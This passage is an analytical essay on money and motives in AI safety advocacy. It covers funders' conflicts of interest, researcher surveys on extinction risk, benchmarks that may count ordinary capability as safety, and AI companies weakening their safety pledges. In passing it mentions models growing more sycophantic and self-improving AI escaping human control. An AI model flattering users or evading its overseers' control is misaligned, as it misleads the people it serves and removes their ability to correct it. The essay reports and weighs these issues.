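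Some of this wealth is tied to the companies that safety groups are supposed to watch. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. In 2022 the writer Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that most of the $580 million Anthropic had just raised came from effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping online community devoted to clear reasoning. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and Greenpeace as one "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties.

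About $500 million of that $580 million investment in Anthropic came from Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses. It was the largest early investment in the company by an effective altruist, but after FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the shares to repay creditors, so none of the proceeds funded safety research.

Much more money may be coming. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Torres (2026) predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the company's share sale would send billions of dollars to effective altruism, which Torres considers a dangerous cult.

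A charity that expects to receive a founder's Anthropic shares will have more to spend if Anthropic does well, even though the founder doesn't get richer by giving them away. This is a real conflict of interest, but it differs from the one Sacks describes because it gives the charity a reason to go easy on Anthropic, whether or not the charity also has a reason to frighten the public.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in November 2026 that this had happened, and that some groups had kept silent about Anthropic for fear of losing funds. This is one person's account, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Checking it would mean comparing what groups with and without Anthropic-linked donors published about the same events. At least one group, MIRI, is an exception, since it has taken Open Philanthropy's money and still wants a halt that would end Anthropic's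 main business.

The "complex" is also tiny beside the industry it criticises. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, almost 1,800 times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. Even if Open Philanthropy's spending had grown twentyfold since then, the share sale would still be nearly 90 times larger. This comparison excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A few tens of millions of dollars can still have a large effect in politics, where a research group with 30 employees may be the only one a legislator's staff can call.

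### Alexander's case against a plot

Alexander returned to the subject in his October 2026 essay, which mostly defends companies' warnings rather than campaigners' salaries, though its evidence bears on both. He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be stupid. He concludes that the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all "clearly false".

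His evidence about the leaders is good, at least for Amodei. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. So when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, he had supported the idea for nine years and can't have made it up for the share sale.

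Other leaders also spoke about the risk early. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book that campaigns against superintelligence, quotes a 2011 interview in which Shane Legg was asked how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI. He answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Legg had co-founded DeepMind the year before, so the interview doesn't quite fit Alexander's argument, but his 2007 doctoral thesis was already about superintelligence. Sam Altman fits the argument less well. At about the time he co-founded OpenAI, he said that AI would probably end the world but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies", so he seems to have had both the fear and the business plan from the start.

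Alexander's 2022 "fossil fuel community" essay also makes "clearly false" sound too strong. In it, he considered rules that would let only three big companies do the most advanced research, provided they did it slowly and carefully. He thought such rules would satisfy safety advocates and delight the three companies. He hated the idea but said he would "swallow my pride and go along" if safety required it. This was one option among several, and his motive was plainly not profit. But he was describing the bootleggers and Baptists theory from the Baptists' side, and the theory doesn't require anyone to plot.

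Alexander's argument about outside experts starts with the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both began warning the public in 2023, while Yann LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google that year. He also cites Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit but has since joined OpenAI's board. The views of a few famous people don't show what the field thinks, so the argument depends mostly on a survey.

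### What 1,580 researchers were asked

The survey appears in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts is a research project led by Katja Grace, and it has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. One question is how likely advances in AI are to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Alexander, more than half of the 2024 respondents answered 10% or higher.

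The question joins two outcomes, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely should still give a high number if they expect people to survive comfortably under machines they can't overrule. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad, depending on the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the version quoted above in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

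A bigger worry is that the researchers who replied may not be typical of those contacted. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. A median of 5% means that at least half of those who answered gave 5% or more. Half of 15% is 7.5%, so unless we assume that the people who didn't reply would have answered similarly, we can be sure only that at least about one in 13 of the researchers contacted thought the risk was that high.

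In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to think the survey's respondents represent the researchers who were invited. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Researchers were offered payment, which should attract people with no strong views. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. People with first degrees from Asia replied less often than others but gave higher estimates of the risk, so more replies from them might have raised the result.

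Grace's best evidence is that people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%. Committed safety campaigners therefore didn't produce the headline figure. But this also means that many of the answers behind it came from people who had barely considered the question. Grace sees little reason to treat the answers as reliable forecasts.

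Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey, and that Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Grace thinks objectors like Dietterich are a small share of those who didn't reply. A tiny informal poll put the share at about 10%, which she suspects is too high.

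A self-selected sample can be badly misleading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked nearly the same question of people at a Harvard event on the subject, and their mean estimate before it began was 50.5%. They came because the subject interested them, so their answers shouldn't be treated as those of AI researchers or the public.

Grace also responds to the suspicion that her results are meant to please her funders. She says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to flatter anyone. That is a reasonable defence of the survey, though Sacks might cite the easy funding as evidence for his own case.

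### A survey that found something else

A team at University College London got very different results by asking an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 of the answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
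| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Errors and poor performance | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam presents this as a corrective to headlines about extinction, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe some decades away and still worry most about misinformation this year, just as most people worry more about money than about nuclear war. The response rate was 4% by Grace's account, lower than in the AI Impacts survey.

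Together, the surveys suggest that many researchers assign a serious probability to disaster when asked, but few bring it up themselves. That is weaker than Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as company leaders who talk about the danger constantly. Both surveys do support his narrower point that the worry doesn't come from company payrolls. Karanam found that the same small share of researchers named existential risk in universities and in industry, and Grace found medians of at least 5% in both groups.

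The share of researchers who want safety work to have a higher priority has also risen, from 47% in 2016 to 68% in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and Alexander gives 72% for 2024. However, the 2021 paper described AI safety to its respondents as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions, so people who only wanted more reliable software could have agreed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That result would be much harder to explain as a wish for better software.

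*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. This doesn't show that learning the arguments persuades anyone, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI risk, and those who find the arguments silly tend to stop reading.

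### What people gave up, and what that proves

The best evidence that the fear is sincere comes from people who risked or gave up money by acting on it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic. He also wrote, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that executives often tone down their fears when they talk to the press.

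In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Signing was a smaller sacrifice than resigning, since the signatories kept their jobs and shares. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so signing didn't mean defying management.

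Resignations like Kokotajlo's are hard to reconcile with the idea that people warn about AI for the money, because an experienced researcher who wanted to get rich would stay at the company. This argument doesn't cover Greenwood's new graduates and bloggers, who may have no lucrative offer to turn down and for whom grant-funded work could be the best job available.

Sincerity doesn't make a belief true, however. People have given up their fortunes for false religions, which is more or less Torres's point in calling effective altruism a cult. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, and his willingness to risk $2 million shows that he means it. Whether he is right depends on the arguments about goals and control, not on how much he risked. But an insider like Kokotajlo also knows what the companies are building, which outsiders can't easily find out.

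Funding can also skew a field's published work when all its researchers are honest. Suppose 100 researchers hold a wide range of views about the danger, and a very worried donor funds the ten who seem to understand the problem best. The donor will probably choose the most worried researchers, because they will seem the most perceptive. Those ten then publish full time while the other 90 work on other things. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but the published work is now much gloomier than the field as a whole. This seems a more realistic account of what safety funding could do than Sacks's phrase, and it would be hard to detect by looking for hypocrites.

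Commissioned research raises the same problem. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) announced a survey of national security experts. Most thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI was already at or above what they would accept for the sake of leading the world in AI. This result was very favourable to the Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, but the respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, who don't depend on the institute for their income. A sceptical reader should check how the researchers chose the respondents and worded the questions before concluding that the funding explains the result.

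### The money on the other side

The campaign against AI safety rules also has rich backers. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Political action committees raise money to influence elections, and those called super PACs can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The main backers were Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Joe Lonsdale, the Anthropic investor who warned that safety rules could create an oligopoly, also supported it. The opening pledges were more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

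Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A committee linked to the group soon spent $450,000 supporting Alex Bores, the New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, in his run for Congress. Leading the Future had already made Bores its first declared target.

The AI industry doesn't fund a single position. OpenAI's president and Anthropic were financing opposite sides of the same election. But Anthropic's gift makes it harder to describe safety advocates as outsiders. A group that campaigns for AI rules with a developer's money is in a difficult position if that developer breaks its own promises. Hendrycks's complaint would apply more strongly to such a group than to a university laboratory.

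### Ten thousand posts against the "doomers"

After Coxon's resignation on 8 September, a wave of posts on Twitter accused safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out where the posts came from. Tyler Johnston is not a neutral observer, because he leads the Midas Project, an advocacy group that monitors and criticises AI companies, and is close to the people under attack.

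Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the accusation. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, but each became much more common after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay on pacing.

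Many of the most vocal accounts had ties to the industry or the White House. Johnston names Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and three political groups: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. But he also found frequent posts from people with no known industry ties, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and a few critics on the left who think fear of AI is industry hype.

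This is useful evidence that people with money at stake helped spread the attack, but much weaker evidence of coordination. Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views, and anyone who disliked AI safety had a reason to write about it that week, even without instructions. Proving coordination would take something like a contract, a payment or a shared draft.

Johnston's figures also can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism came from the industry, because he looked for accounts that were pushing the accusation and then examined who they belonged to. He had no comparison group either. If Sacks ran the same searches on posts that praised Coxon, he would presumably find dozens of accounts with ties to Open Philanthropy and a rise in posts on the same days. Keyword searches can also miscount, since a person who writes "doomer cult" may be complaining about the phrase.

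Johnston concedes that many safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny. He says the charge of running a paid messaging campaign applies equally to the accusers and their targets. If so, the charge is no reason to favor either side.

If someone profits from a claim, that is a reason to check it, and the profit matters most when the claim can't be checked. When Amodei describes what an unreleased model can do, the public has little except his word, so his shares in Anthropic are a fair reason for doubt. Financial interest matters far less when readers can judge the argument themselves. Torres asks for 97 more paid newsletter subscribers to cover the year's bills, but that doesn't answer what Torres says about effective altruism. Sacks's case for relying on lawsuits would fail for the largest disasters even if he had never invested in technology. His objection to letting competitors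 agree on a slowdown would still be serious if Andreessen Horowitz had paid him to make it.

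## Whether companies' conduct matches their safety claims

Critics accuse companies of safetywashing when they break or weaken their safety promises, or when they describe ordinary improvements in their models as progress on safety. Outsiders can check the promises against the record, but the second practice is harder to spot because the improvements are real.

### Counting ordinary progress as safety

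In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this second kind in the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets better at everything, a company can raise it just by training a larger model.

The researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order.

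| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
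| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three benchmarks hardly differ from such tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general ability.

A measure can mislead without anyone cheating. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 80% confidence is worse calibrated, yet it scores 0.10 because it makes fewer mistakes. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1%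 for a measure that isolates calibration.

Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind reported results on part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a safety metric, although that part mostly tests whether a model can answer questions. BBQ's creators had included that part only for comparison.

Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which helped create some of the benchmarks that came out well, including WMDP. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, also led the work on ETHICS, which came out badly, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the results.

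### Safety that comes with capability

One objection is that safety that improves with capability is still safety. If a larger model stops repeating a medical myth, patients benefit whichever team gets the credit. Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They expect such problems to shrink as models improve, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that won't shrink. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, adds that there may be little computing power to spare for safety if AI starts to automate its own development.

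A high correlation therefore means that a better score is no evidence of safety work beyond building a better model. It doesn't make the benchmark worthless or the company dishonest. A better score also doesn't mean that total risk has fallen, since the same progress gives models more knowledge of weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons, which GPT-2 could not.

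The method can also make deliberate safety work look like ordinary progress, because the correlations partly reflect how companies chose to train the models in the sample. If every developer worked hardest on jailbreak resistance in its most capable models, resistance would start to correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to recalculate the correlations as training methods change.

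Later studies suggest that results depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, models read records of what agents did and pick out the unsafe ones. Models' headline scores on R-Judge correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16 with the same test. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score.

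Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The score doesn't separate refusing a task from failing at it, so incompetence may explain some of that result. The correlation that Wang and colleagues put at 0.16 was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, so the figures in *Safetywashing*, which come from 26 models, may also be less stable than their decimal places suggest.

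Sycophancy increased with capability in 2024, but it doesn't always. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than its smaller one, but that the larger Gemini 3.0 models were slightly less so. Capability can also improve with little change in safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights in people's actual circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, found that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general progress would predict. This is a good reason to ask how much companies spend on such training.

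### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

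Even if OpenAI had kept it, the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power the company had in July 2023 and none of what it bought later. If the company's supply tripled every year, that fixed amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still make up the amount through other teams. But it gave no public account of how much the original team received, so nobody outside the company could have confirmed that it had kept its word. OpenAI has since paused training of its most advanced models, a sacrifice that may do more for safety than the missing computers would have.

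### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a bolder promise in September 2023, without waiting for any competitor to do the same. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stronger safeguards, and if a model became too capable for the safeguards Anthropic had, the company would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

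In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4, as it had promised in its safety policy, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. About a week earlier, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for such models, so that it no longer had to protect them from theft by sophisticated insiders. A policy written in advance should prevent such last-minute changes.

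The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors went ahead. The new policy added regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals. Anthropic also promised a delay if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

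Kaplan's reason is plausible, since a company that paused alone might lose its influence and barely delay superintelligence. But the old promise mattered most when competitors were going ahead, because a company hardly needs a promise to stop when everyone else has stopped. Under the new version, Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is in the lead.

In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf says that Anthropic always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to ordinary chatbot errors. She says the company was now giving up a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Calling it a veneer goes too far, because Anthropic did apply stricter protections to Opus 4, a product people could buy. Her complaint about ordinary errors is stronger, since the policy's pause would never have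 applied to a model that merely gave patients bad advice.

### Late safety reports and outside scorecards

Google and xAI made narrower promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they and 14 other companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they applied them. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a safety report. The short report it published about three weeks later left out much that outside experts wanted to know. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google said it was keeping its public commitments.

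xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final framework. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, then published both documents in August. In each case the documents did appear, but a report that comes out after the public has started using a model can't inform anyone's decision about whether to release it.

The Future of Life Institute publishes grades for AI companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The institute collects evidence from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of experts assigns the grades. In the December 2025 edition, which used 35 indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep superintelligence under control.

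SaferAI, a French nonprofit, instead scores how well a company's risk management compares with good practice in other industries. In mid-2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Both scorecards put Anthropic first, but they differ on whether Google is ahead of Meta, so the middle of the ranking depends on the method. Both also rely heavily on company disclosures, so a company can improve its grade by writing better documents. The grades predate the February change to Anthropic's policy.

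### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic, which ranked first on both scorecards, attracted the most organised accusation of safetywashing. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to appeal to investors, staff and the public. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

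The evidence for the first accusation is good. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that, according to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had said in September that the company was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...".

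That month Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, but *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) found no sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. Legum wrote within days of Amodei's essay, too soon to expect much change. Anthropic has mostly offered to slow down if others do. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal depended on agreement from competitors around the world and a way to enforce it. In that sense the company is racing, though it says it would like everyone to stop.

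Few would dispute that Anthropic uses its safety reputation commercially, which is misleading only if the reputation is undeserved. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture from the stage at Nasdaq on the day of the listing.

Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it made the main change openly. It published the new policy in February, and Kaplan defended it to a national magazine. "Quietly" better describes the narrowing of the security standard in 2025, because far fewer people noticed it.

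The best evidence on lobbying is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that *Politico* published in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Requiring the risk to be imminent would exclude many dangers. For example, a model that helps somebody plan a biological attack might cause no deaths for a year. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

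Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft bill put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that people who circulate a bill are normally understood to be asking for what it contains. Anthropic then agreed to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

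The draft would have served Anthropic's interests, since the government had forced the company to withdraw two models in June. That experience also gave Anthropic a legitimate reason to want limits on arbitrary blocking. But published tests and a right of appeal could have provided those limits without a threshold so high that few models would ever meet it.

### Who signed, and what they agree on

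The Center for AI Safety led the campaign, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, and the leaders of PauseAI, a protest movement that wants to pause AI development. Other signatories include Gary Marcus, Émile Torres and Guillaume Verdon, who under the name "Beff Jezos" founded e/acc, a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

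The range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, but it also limits what readers can conclude from the signatures. If Anthropic stopped training new models, Soares would presumably be pleased and Verdon would not. They can agree that the company says one thing and does another, or that it is gathering too much power, without agreeing on what it should do instead.

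Some of the people involved have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Hendrycks has advised xAI, though for a salary of one dollar and no shares. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on open models that strict safety rules might limit. Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. These interests are a reason to check the accusations, but the February policy and the leaked bill are public, and their contents don't depend on who cites them. Most of the mathematicians and philosophers on the list have no obvious stake.

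The statement admits that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, and singles the company out because it alone presents itself as a safety company. This approach punishes a company for making promises. A developer that never promised to pause can't break that promise, and other companies may conclude that they should promise less. But a trusted company can do harm that an openly reckless one can't, if good researchers join or regulators relax because of its reputation.

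Whether Anthropic is "safe" depends on a standard that the statement doesn't give. Chauncey Starr's limit for nuclear power was about one death a year per 10,000 people. Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years works out to over 1% a year, more than 100 times Starr's limit. His estimate covered AI from all companies, but by this measure no frontier developer is safe, including those that say less about the danger.

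An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan later in November that the company has sought to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially, and that it remains true to its vision. This general defence doesn't answer the specific accusations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on self-improving AI.

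### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Critics quoted by McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, expect the share sale to test whether Anthropic still puts safety ahead of profit. The company's filing gives outside shareholders very little power over that. As *Fortune* reported in October, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

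The founders can give away the 80% of their wealth they have pledged and keep that vote. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, so four of the seven could leave without ending it. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

These terms protect Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster. If the board delays a model for safety reasons, shareholders can sell their shares but can't vote the directors out. The terms offer much less protection against the founders, who would decide whether a danger was serious enough to give up billions in revenue. Staff who own shares also lose money when a delay pushes the price down. Because Anthropic designed its own structure, it can't easily blame shareholders if it puts speed first.

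### Building dangerous AI in order to make it safe

Anthropic's deeper defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for a careful company to be at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. A company there can study the most advanced models, show competitors that safeguards are affordable and influence legislators. On Hacker News, a programmers' forum, the user kouteiheika quotes what appears to be Anthropic's description of this strategy as a "calculated bet", then asks how working with the Pentagon and Palantir makes anyone safer.

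Whether a careful company reduces the risk by joining the race depends on how much it speeds everyone up. Suppose that whichever company first builds superintelligence determines the outcome, with a 20% chance of disaster if it is careless and 10% if it is careful. Without a careful company, the risk is 20%. If a careful one joins and has a one-in-four chance of coming first, the risk falls to 17.5%. But if the added competition makes every company cut corners and raises each one's risk by a fifth, the total becomes 21%, higher than if the careful company had stayed out. In this example, any increase above about 14% would outweigh the benefit. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

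Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and signed the statement, rejects the bet altogether. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she calls Anthropic perhaps the "most insidious" AI company because it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it, though nobody knows this.

A simpler reply is that every company in the race can make the same argument, and each new one gave the others another competitor to worry about. OpenAI's founders feared leaving the technology to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, then started xAI and presented it as a safer alternative.

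This doesn't prove that all of them are equally careless, but the argument alone can't show which company deserves trust, so the evidence has to come from conduct. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public and lost government business rather than lift its two bans. Those costly decisions support the claim that it behaves differently. Its decision in February is evidence against that claim, because a company that keeps going whenever its rivals do will behave much as they do at the critical moment.

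Amodei has promised to let in outside evaluators. If they can publish their findings without the company's permission, they could provide better evidence than anything the company says about itself.
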